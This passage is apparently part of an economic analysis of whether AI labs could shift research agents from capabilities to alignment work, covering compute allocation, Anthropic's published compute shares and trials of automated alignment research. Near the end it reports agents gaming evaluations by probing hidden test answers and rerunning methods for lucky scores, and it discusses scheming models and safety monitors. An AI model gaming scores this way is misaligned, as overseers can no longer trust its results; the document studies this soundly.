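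Both tables treat a cut in labor as if everyone worked more slowly. Under the earlier range for how much parallel copies are worth, removing 20% of the copies instead would slow software progress by 1% to 2% in the second row of the CES column and by 3% to 8% in the last row.

Even these figures could overstate how much the last agents a lab adds contribute. Over the year, Anthropic's staff got much better models as well as more copies of them, and the acceleration reflects both. Judging by TasteVal, better models could account for a good part of the gain, and a lab that moves some copies to alignment work still has the better model for capabilities research. METR's assessment is therefore better evidence of AI's total value to capabilities research than of the marginal value of another thousand copies.

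### The data that would decide

The most useful missing number is Anthropic's monthly experiment compute since 2024, not counting training or its agents' inference. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend while software progress became 2.5 times as fast, labor is much more valuable than the σ = 0.5 example implies. If it rose to about 2.5 times that trend, the data would fit complementarity, but there would have been no labor surplus. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The check would have shown how much compute alignment work already gets, but it would not have been enough by itself to tell which of these two cases is right.

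It would also help to know how hard it is for research teams at Anthropic to get chips. If they now wait much longer than they did a year ago, or give up more training and customer revenue to get them, labor has probably outgrown compute. With the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, readers would also not have to guess how much of the gain in capabilities came from software.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up that tracks agent use, its cost relative to human labor, how researchers spend their time, the number of research experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the capability index. If OpenAI also reported the compute those experiments used, outsiders could compare research labor and experiment compute with the capability index at a second lab.

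Labor also needs a better measure than polls or lines of code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested a single coding task, and AI probably helps more with that task than with research as a whole.

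The pilot compared better agents with worse ones. A lab could adapt it to run the randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggested, giving every team the same model but varying the number of copies and the amount of compute for experiments. The results from teams with little compute could then be used to estimate directly what a lab short of compute loses when it takes copies away.

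## Agents and experiments run on the same chips

According to premise 3, the chips that run a lab's last agents would add little if used for experiments instead. Whether that is true depends on how many chips the agents use and how well the lab divides its compute between agents and experiments.

In an Anthropic project from April 2026, nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, which probably includes the agents' experiments. If that rate is roughly typical, ten thousand agents running around the clock would cost about $2 billion a year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of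 2026. The agents would take about 5% of a year's spending at that pace, and a larger share of what is left for research after training models and serving customers.

### The value of the last chip

Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of research compute to divide between agents and experiments, with a separate budget for training. If moving a chip from agents to experiments would speed up software progress, the lab should move it, and keep moving chips until one more would add the same amount to progress in either use.

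Let A be the compute that runs agents and C the experiment compute, with output elasticities e_A and e_C. One more chip for agents adds e_A × S/A to the rate of software progress, S, and one more chip for experiments adds e_C × S/C. The two are equal when

A / (A + C) = e_A / (e_A + e_C)

So the agents' share of research compute equals their elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities. The same logic gives labor's elasticity from spending shares, but this version counts only chips, so it doesn't require guessing salaries or stock awards.

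A lab that follows this rule has no surplus agents. If the last thousand agents added nothing, the lab would have switched them off and used their chips to run more experiments. The earlier CES example could not show this because it assumed that agents used no compute.

Moving agents can still be cheap, but for a different reason. Since the last chip adds the same in both uses, it makes little difference to capabilities research whether a chip that goes to alignment used to run an agent or an experiment. What matters is how many chips leave. For small moves,

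% loss in software progress ≈ (e_A + e_C) × % of research compute moved

If agents use only a small part of the compute, moving a fifth of them moves very few chips.

The same thing happens even if agents and experiments cannot replace each other at all. Suppose, ignoring the lab's people, that a lab has 100 chips, and that agents running on 12 of them can keep exactly the other 88 busy with experiments. The lab then moves a fifth of its agents to alignment, along with the 2.4 chips they run on. If it changes nothing else, a fifth of its experiments have no agents to run them, and output falls by 20%. If it also switches a few experiment chips to running agents, so that the remaining 97.6 chips keep the old proportions, output falls by only 2.4%. Under strong complementarity, the extra scientists in the laboratory with one microscope were useless because it had already hired too many, but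 a lab that has chosen its mix well needs every agent until it rebalances.

### What a fifth of the agents would cost

Suppose agents take 12% of a lab's research compute, and experiments have an output elasticity of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's function. The rule then puts the agents' elasticity at

0.45 × 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 0.06

If the lab moves a fifth of its agents to alignment, along with the chips they run on, software progress slows by 1.4%. Taking the same number of chips from experiments instead would slow it by 1.2%.

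The result depends heavily on the 12%.

| Agents' share of research compute | Implied elasticity of agents | Software progress lost, 20% of agents moved | Software progress lost, half moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 12% | 0.06 | 1.4% | 4% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 10% | 27% |

A loss of 1.4% is far below the 12% that Greenblatt's function gave for moving a fifth of all labor. Part of the gap arises because the 12% figure included people and treated the cut as everyone working more slowly. The rest is a real conflict between the two estimates. Agents did about 76% of the workdays at OpenAI in August. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, agents would account for 76% of labor's elasticity of 0.55, or about 0.42. Since agents use only 12% of research compute, the last chip given to them would then be worth nearly seven times as much as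 the last chip given to experiments, and the lab should keep adding agents until they used 48% of the compute.

A lab may keep its agents' share at 12% because it has good reason to think the last agents added are worth much less than people, or because it hasn't caught up with what agents can now do, and the share alone doesn't show which. In the second case, the loss from moving a fifth of the agents would be about 9%, not 1.4%.

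The calculation is also unreliable for very large moves. With the elasticity fixed at 0.06, a lab could move 90% of its agents to alignment work and lose only 13% of its software progress. That seems implausible for a lab whose agents write most of its code. As agents become scarce, the remaining ones do the most valuable work, so moving each additional agent should slow progress more.

### When a lab's compute is badly divided

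The rule assumes that someone keeps the division of compute up to date. Suppose the right share for agents is 12%, but staff have started so many copies that agents now use 24%. This creates the surplus that the original argument needs, because the last chip given to agents then adds about 43% as much to software progress as the last chip given to experiments. Moving half the agents to alignment would slow software progress by 4%, while taking the same number of chips from experiments would slow it by 7%.

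Even those surplus chips would speed up software progress by about 2% if the lab used them for experiments instead of alignment. Moving them to alignment leaves software progress about 6% slower than it would be if the lab made the best use of all its chips. Managers who notice the imbalance will probably want the chips for experiments.

The error can also run the other way. If agents should have 24% of the compute but have only 12%, each agent is worth more than the chips it runs on, and the loss from moving agents is larger than the rule predicts. Tadepalli expects frontier labs to reconsider their division of compute every month, which would normally keep both errors small. The errors may be larger now, because OpenAI's agent use was roughly doubling every month while the company's compute spending, by You's estimate, grows about threefold a year. If research compute grew at that pace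 and agents started with 3% of it, three more monthly doublings would bring them to about 18%. An elasticity calculated from the 3% share would be only a seventh of one calculated from the 18% share.

Some chips also suit agents better than experiments. A large experiment needs many chips with fast connections, while an agent can run on a few. If a lab has older or scattered chips that it can't use for large experiments, agents on those chips take little from capabilities research, and premise 3 is true of them. But the lab could still use such chips for small tests or to serve customers, so moving them to alignment may reduce revenue rather than slow progress. Anthropic's finance chief has described the company's compute as largely interchangeable, which suggests it has few such chips.

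Most formal models include only one or two uses of compute, so they are of little help here. Tadepalli, for example, models the inference compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the division of compute among inference, experiments and training to future research.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives some numbers on how the company divides its compute and also covers how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

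Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20. News reports disagree on what a second figure, about 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, which would be close to the quantity in the worked example. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven R&D.

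The second reading is more likely. The Chinese report appeared the day after the release and is much more detailed, and it would be natural to give a figure for safety's share of AI-driven work alongside one for its share of all work. So the 12% in the worked example is an assumption, and it may be quite far from Anthropic's actual share.

On the second reading, the two figures still imply that AI-driven R&D used at most half of the total compute. If it had used more, safety's 12% of it would have exceeded the 6% of the total that went to safety. This limit is not very informative, since moving a fifth of the agents would take 10% of the total if AI-driven R&D used half. The figures do show that safety research relied more on AI, since a chip used for safety was about twice as likely to be doing AI-driven work as a chip used for anything else.

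If EconoTimes is right instead, the worked example still needs adjusting. AI-driven R&D might include the experiments that agents launch, which would make the agents' own share smaller. But Anthropic's R&D compute probably also includes large training runs. If those runs used half of it, 12% of the total would be 24% of research compute, and moving a fifth of the agents would mean a loss of about 3%.

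A figure from July may also be out of date. IT之家 reports that AI led about 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommended in March that companies track how they distribute compute and how much of their R&D spending goes to capital instead of labor. Outsiders would need separate figures for agents, experiments and training, over several months, to apply the allocation rule.

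### Why safety gets so little compute

Safety gets only 6% of the compute, which seems strange if moving agents to safety work slows capabilities research so little. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it counts work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work and leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers. The company also points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute understates its share of effort.

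Still, Anthropic could apparently give safety more compute without slowing down much. Doubling safety's share to 12% would cut the compute left for capabilities by 6.4%. With the elasticities from the worked example, this would slow software progress by about 3%. If the cut also applied to training, it would reduce growth in training compute too. But Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so a one-time cut of that size equals two and a half weeks of growth.

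To move compute to safety, a lab also has to think that the extra safety research is worth the lost capabilities progress. Suppose it divides compute so that one more chip would be worth the same to it in either field, which is also how it should divide compute between agents and experiments. If 1% more compute increased progress in both fields by the same percentage, a split of 94% for capabilities and 6% for safety would mean that the lab valued a 1% gain in capabilities progress about 16 times as much as a 1% gain in safety progress. If 1% more compute helped safety research only a fifth as much as capabilities research, the ratio would be about 3.

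A lab that spends a small share of its compute on safety may still care a fair amount about it. Or it may spend on safety only when a misbehaving model gets in the way of its products, as one commenter suggested in the 2025 exchange about using AI for alignment. Either way, the small share does not show that moving agents to alignment work is expensive, but it does show that a low cost has not been enough to make a lab do it on a large scale.

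### Whether companies would move their agents

Dickens, who started that exchange, expected AI companies to keep most of their AI workers on capabilities, as they do with people. He argued that if it makes sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it should make just as much sense to put most of the people on it. Companies say they have to advance capabilities to stay competitive, and he expected the first company with human-level AI to have the same excuse, because a rival would be only a few months behind.

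He considered the reply that companies will behave differently once their models are nearly dangerous. He would have found it more convincing if they were already being careful.

Greenblatt replied that the plan might not require companies to change their priorities. If a company devotes 5% of its resources to alignment now and still does so when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce would become more powerful just as alignment became harder and more important. He thought this might be enough to keep pace with capabilities, though the chance of success would keep rising with a larger share. Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably would not be.

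A constant share would work better if compute limits capabilities research more than alignment research. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labor makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. If alignment research had no such compute limit and followed Greenblatt's labor exponent, the same increase would make it about 3.5 times as fast. Alignment would gain on capabilities even if the lab reassigned no agents. This result depends heavily on the assumption about alignment, which Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt. They suggest that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior.

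Dickens's comparison with people also has a weakness. If agents account for 0.06 of labor's 0.55 elasticity and people for the other 0.49, moving a fifth of the agents to alignment reduces capabilities output by 1.4%, while moving a fifth of the people reduces it by 10%. A company could reasonably keep most of its people on capabilities and still send many of its agents to alignment.

If IT之家 has the 12% right, safety's share of AI-driven R&D at Anthropic was twice its share of R&D overall, so the company does use AI somewhat differently from its other research resources. But about 88% of the compute in AI-driven R&D still went to capabilities or to work that served both purposes, which is much closer to what Dickens predicted than to a large-scale move to alignment. The figures cover a single week, before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company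 expects them to shift if such a slowdown happens.

### Moving compute instead of labor

People who want to slow AI down sometimes also propose moving resources from capabilities to safety, but they usually mean compute rather than labor. If compute is the bottleneck, moving compute has a very different effect from moving labor. The table uses the lab from the earlier worked example, with 10 units of labor and 1 unit of experiment compute, and treats labor as if it needed no chips.

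| What the lab moves out of capabilities | Software progress lost, Greenblatt's function | Software progress lost, CES with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labor | 12% | 2% |
| 20% of experiment compute | 10% | 19% |
| 70% of labor | 48% | 17% |
| 70% of experiment compute | 42% | 68% |

With Greenblatt's function, it hardly matters which input the lab moves to alignment. In the CES case, moving compute slows software progress almost in proportion, while moving labor barely slows it. A lab that wants to stay competitive would therefore prefer compute to be the bottleneck, so that it could move labor. Slowing the lab down requires moving its compute, because a compute-limited lab could put most of its agents on alignment and keep advancing at nearly the same speed.

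Limiting the share of compute that agents may use, an option EconoTimes says Anthropic discussed, would also do little by itself. In the 12% example, a lab that had to halve its agents' compute and gave the freed chips to experiments would lose only 1.3% of its software progress. Tadepalli concludes from his analysis of Anthropic's acceleration that regulation should restrict R&D compute. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated research activities crossed a threshold for severe risk, policy would encourage labs to move resources from them to AI applications or to research that makes further automation safer.

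*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) gives the most detailed plan for moving compute. In its example, an AI company cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of its compute to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers. The cut covers agents that work on capabilities as well as experiments and training. With the elasticities from the worked example, cutting agents and experiments by the same 70% or so would slow software progress by 46%, before counting the loss of training compute.

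The compute cut would also reduce the output lost by moving labor. In the CES example, moving a fifth of the labor lowers output by 2% before the cut and by 0.7% after it, because the remaining experiments need fewer agents.

Under the plan, the company logs every workload, including who ran it, on which chips and with what code, and records which jobs its agents launched. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities, then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to find loopholes. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

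Deciding which workloads count as capabilities compute is the hard part. Dean and Larsen include any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that advance capabilities a lot. Mislabeled work is one of the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. As a check, they want each disclosure to describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use.

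The same difficulty affects a lab that moves only agents. If it assigns a thousand of them to making models follow instructions more reliably, it might call this alignment work, but customers would also get a more useful product, and Dean and Larsen would count the compute as capabilities. The lab would regain some of the capabilities progress it gave up by moving the agents. That would help it compete, but the move would slow it down less than some people might be counting on.

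## Whether alignment research can use the labor without the compute

In the earlier example, where agents used 12% of research compute, moving a fifth of them to alignment slowed software progress by only 1.4%. That figure assumes the agents take no compute beyond the chips they run on. But alignment researchers run experiments too, and in the example capabilities research has about seven experiment chips for every chip that runs an agent. The next table shows how much the same move slows software progress if the agents also take experiment compute for their new work.

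| Experiment compute per alignment agent, compared with a capabilities agent | Research compute moved to alignment | Software progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| A tenth | 4% | 2% |
| Half | 11% | 6% |
| The same | 20% | 11% |
| Twice as much | 38% | 22% |

Premise 4 can therefore hold even if alignment agents run some experiments. The loss is still small if they run them at a tenth of the usual rate, but at the full rate it is about eight times as large as with no experiments.

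### Greenblatt's two reasons

Greenblatt first argued for premise 4 in the comments on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, the Michael Dickens post that began the 2025 exchange. He thinks safety research is currently shorter of labor than capabilities research. He also thinks researchers could in principle solve a large part of alignment by theory alone, with no compute, while purely theoretical capabilities research seems harder.

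Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic agree that labor is short, writing in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. But a field with little compute will tend to choose projects that need little, and safety gets only about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, wants safety methods that reliably improve as a lab spends more on them. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he asks which method could turn $1 billion of compute into a predictable increase in safety. One of his candidates is a monitor that learns to catch bad behavior by playing against an attacker. He thinks this method could make good use of more than $1 million. If researchers find many such methods, alignment could end up as short of compute as capabilities research.

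In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic leaves a place for theory but expects empirical work to matter most, because there are too many possible systems and failures to explore "from the armchair alone."

### Frontier models and frontier compute

The same document argues that safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. Researchers also have to learn how risks and methods change as models grow.

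Dickens thought this meant that alignment experiments would need more and more compute. But a lab's alignment researchers can use the frontier models it trains for customers anyway, so they need only enough compute to run these models and fine-tune them, which means giving them a little extra training.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about how to automate alignment research, describes a case where alignment research could need a lot of compute. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, might turn out to produce models that scheme, meaning they secretly work against their developers. Researchers might then have to try many different forms of pre-training, and Carlsmith notes that those experiments could quickly become compute-intensive. Agents moved to that work would compete with capabilities research for large training runs.

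Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, once seemed to require similarly large amounts of compute. In 2024 an Anthropic team studied Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, or features. The team thought it had probably found only a tiny fraction of the features. With the methods of the time, finding all of them in every layer would have taken much more compute than training the model. The team called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

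Approaches that need less compute have since appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. Using the neurons doesn't require training a second network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features from transcoders, another kind of extra network, are really neurons. The training and evaluation compute it lists adds up to roughly 900 to 1,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. One run of the smallest sample task that OpenRSI lists for AI research agents takes more than five times as many hours on the similar H100.

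These studies used small models, and fully explaining a frontier model would still be a huge job. But much of the work would be labeling neurons and checking the labels, which Hobbhahn thinks agents can do.

### Two trials of automated alignment research

The earlier estimate of what agents cost comes from Wen and colleagues' April 2026 trial. The trial was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

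Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the cost included both model training and the agents' tokens. The models had only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each fine-tuning run took under two hours.

The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, but a second one failed on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they applied it badly. Even so, alignment research may need expensive tests on large models, as capabilities research does.

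In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known alignment failures to work on, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

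After 6.4 hours on average, the agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

This kind of research uses very little experiment compute. Training 150 methods takes about 75 chip-hours, and five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours at roughly $4 each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the training costs about a quarter as much as the agents. In the 12% example, capabilities experiments use about seven times as much compute as the agents do, so an alignment agent needs only about a thirtieth as much experiment compute as a capabilities agent. The true fraction is probably higher, since the trial also used compute for evaluation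 and the $4 is a retail price. But even if it were three times as high, moving a fifth of the agents to this work would slow software progress by only about 2%.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 training sets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's full alignment training has to cover far more than ten problems. But the test suggests that some work on frontier models needs only small amounts of extra training.

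### Which kinds of work need compute

Theory needs no experiments. For example, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes its case entirely by argument. Evaluations require running models but usually not training them. HackBench, a recent example from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), tests whether research agents can locate cheating in research.

Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detect or fix the misalignment. Training a small model to deceive should take about as much compute as training it not to, so the half-hour runs in Chen and colleagues' trial are a reasonable guide. Producing a model that becomes misaligned through realistic frontier training would take far more.

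| Kind of alignment work | Example | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Bowkis and colleagues | None |
| Evaluations | HackBench | Running models, which gets expensive for long tasks |
| Interpretability | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | About 900 to 1,000 H200-hours for a whole paper |
| Misaligned test models | A small model fine-tuned to deceive | Probably about an H200-hour or less each |
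| Training methods on small models | Chen and colleagues | Half an H200-hour per method |
| Training methods on frontier models | Sonnet 5 improving Opus 4.8 | Low for small amounts of fine-tuning, very high for new forms of pre-training |

Alignment experiments could become more expensive as models improve. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Hobbhahn points out that if a safety approach depends on training at scale, the obstacle may be access to training compute rather than labor.

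### How many agents could alignment use?

In Chen and colleagues' trial, ten problems kept fifty agents busy for at most two days. At five agents per problem, ten thousand agents would need two thousand such problems at once, and more soon afterward. Compute would not be the obstacle, because at the trial's rate ten thousand agents would keep about 3,000 chips busy with training. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $20 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure.

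Putting many more agents on each problem would probably help less, because they tend to have the same ideas. In Chen and colleagues' trial, 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy used the same basic approach. In Wen and colleagues' trial, agents without assigned directions quickly converged on a few ideas and made slower progress than agents that each started from a different direction.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Human judgment may be most useful in choosing the problems and the tests. That could explain why agents in Chen and colleagues' trial, where people had already chosen both, did no better when they started from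 a human idea.

Agents might also do part of that work. Hobbhahn imagines a "colony of eval agents" that constantly improves a million complex test scenarios, with people deciding at first which threats the tests should cover. He expects building evaluations to be easier to automate than AI research in general. If he is right, alignment could use far more agents than the two trials suggest.

### Who checks the results

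Agents can produce alignment research much faster than people can check it. In Chen and colleagues' trial, each method cost roughly $8 in agent time and training. The lab's human researchers cost $150 an hour, so one hour of human review per method would cost almost twenty times as much as producing it. The team avoided most of this expense by using scores to pick out the few methods worth reading and having a second AI system check the code before each run. Without a trustworthy score, people would have to read much more.

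Scores can also mislead because agents sometimes cheat. In Wen and colleagues' trial, some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. They note, however, that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. HackBench found that current research agents are not good enough at locating such cheating, so AI reviewers cannot yet replace human ones.

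Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it. The first aims to improve a number. The second is like ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with more experiments. He thinks a lot of alignment research is of this second kind, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work. The third is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. People have a much weaker record of judging this kind, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy show.

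Theory needs the least compute, but much of it is conceptual and therefore hard to check, which is a problem for Greenblatt's second reason. Mathematical proofs are easier to check, though someone still has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to test ways of supervising conceptual research.

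Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. They argue that if developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Ten agreeing studies by copies of one model may also be much weaker evidence than they appear, because the copies share their mistakes. In most fields, later results expose such errors, but a lab cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out whether its alignment research was right.

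Human review could then become the bottleneck. A lab with too few reviewers would gain little from moving more agents to alignment, even if the move barely slowed its capabilities progress. The move could even reduce safety somewhat if a large volume of unchecked research made the lab overconfident.

### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. He scored five areas of each on seven factors, from 1 to 10, where a higher score means that automation should speed up the area more. The scores combine his own ratings with those of three AI models.

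Safety research scores much higher than capabilities research on having labor rather than compute as its bottleneck, averaging 8.1 against 4.5. It scores much lower on how easily researchers can tell success from failure, at 3.4 against 7.5. Wehner gives these two factors equal weight, so they almost cancel out. The other factors mostly favor capabilities research. It relies more on engineering and less on new insights, companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate it, and scheming AIs would be less likely to sabotage it. Alignment theory gets the maximum 10 for its low need for compute but has the lowest overall score. Improving pre-training algorithms is the main exception among the capabilities areas, because it depends heavily on compute.

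Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and says its conclusions are sensitive to the weights. One commenter thought he had underrated an advantage of safety research. The commenter argued that as models become able to do tasks that take weeks, checking whether a change made them more capable will also take longer, while many alignment tests can stay short. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures appear only over days, so some alignment tests may have to be long too.

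The forecast is more about what a lab would gain from moving agents than what it would lose. If Wehner is right, a lab could lose little by moving agents, and alignment could still fail to keep up with capabilities. The two trials suggest that safety research can do better where researchers have good measures of success, and Wehner recommends making more safety problems measurable.

### Alignment work that also improves capabilities

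Other alignment work, besides making models follow instructions more reliably, also makes them more useful. Anthropic's 2023 document uses the term "alignment capabilities" for work on training methods that make models more helpful, honest and reliable, and says these methods are often economically valuable. Customers would also pay to fix several of the problems in Chen and colleagues' trial, such as models inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page.

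If such work recovered half of the value that the agents produced for capabilities research, the loss in the 12% example would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%. But these spillovers make the move less effective if it is meant to help alignment catch up with capabilities. The research methods can spill over too, since a system that lets agents improve a safety score could probably also let them improve a capability score.

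Companies already have commercial reasons to do alignment work that improves their products, so moving agents to alignment would probably add more safety in areas that customers rarely notice, such as detecting scheming or monitoring a lab's own agents. Much of that work needs little experiment compute, but it is often harder to check than a fix that stops a model from making up facts.

Agents moved to alignment would still be short of compute mainly when they worked on new forms of pre-training, full-scale tests or evaluations that take days. Suppose nine tenths of them did work that needed as little compute as the small-model trial, and the rest used as much experiment compute as capabilities agents do. Moving a fifth of a lab's agents would then slow software progress by about 2.5%. The share doing compute-heavy work would probably grow if the research went well, because more of the methods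 that worked on small models would need testing on large ones.
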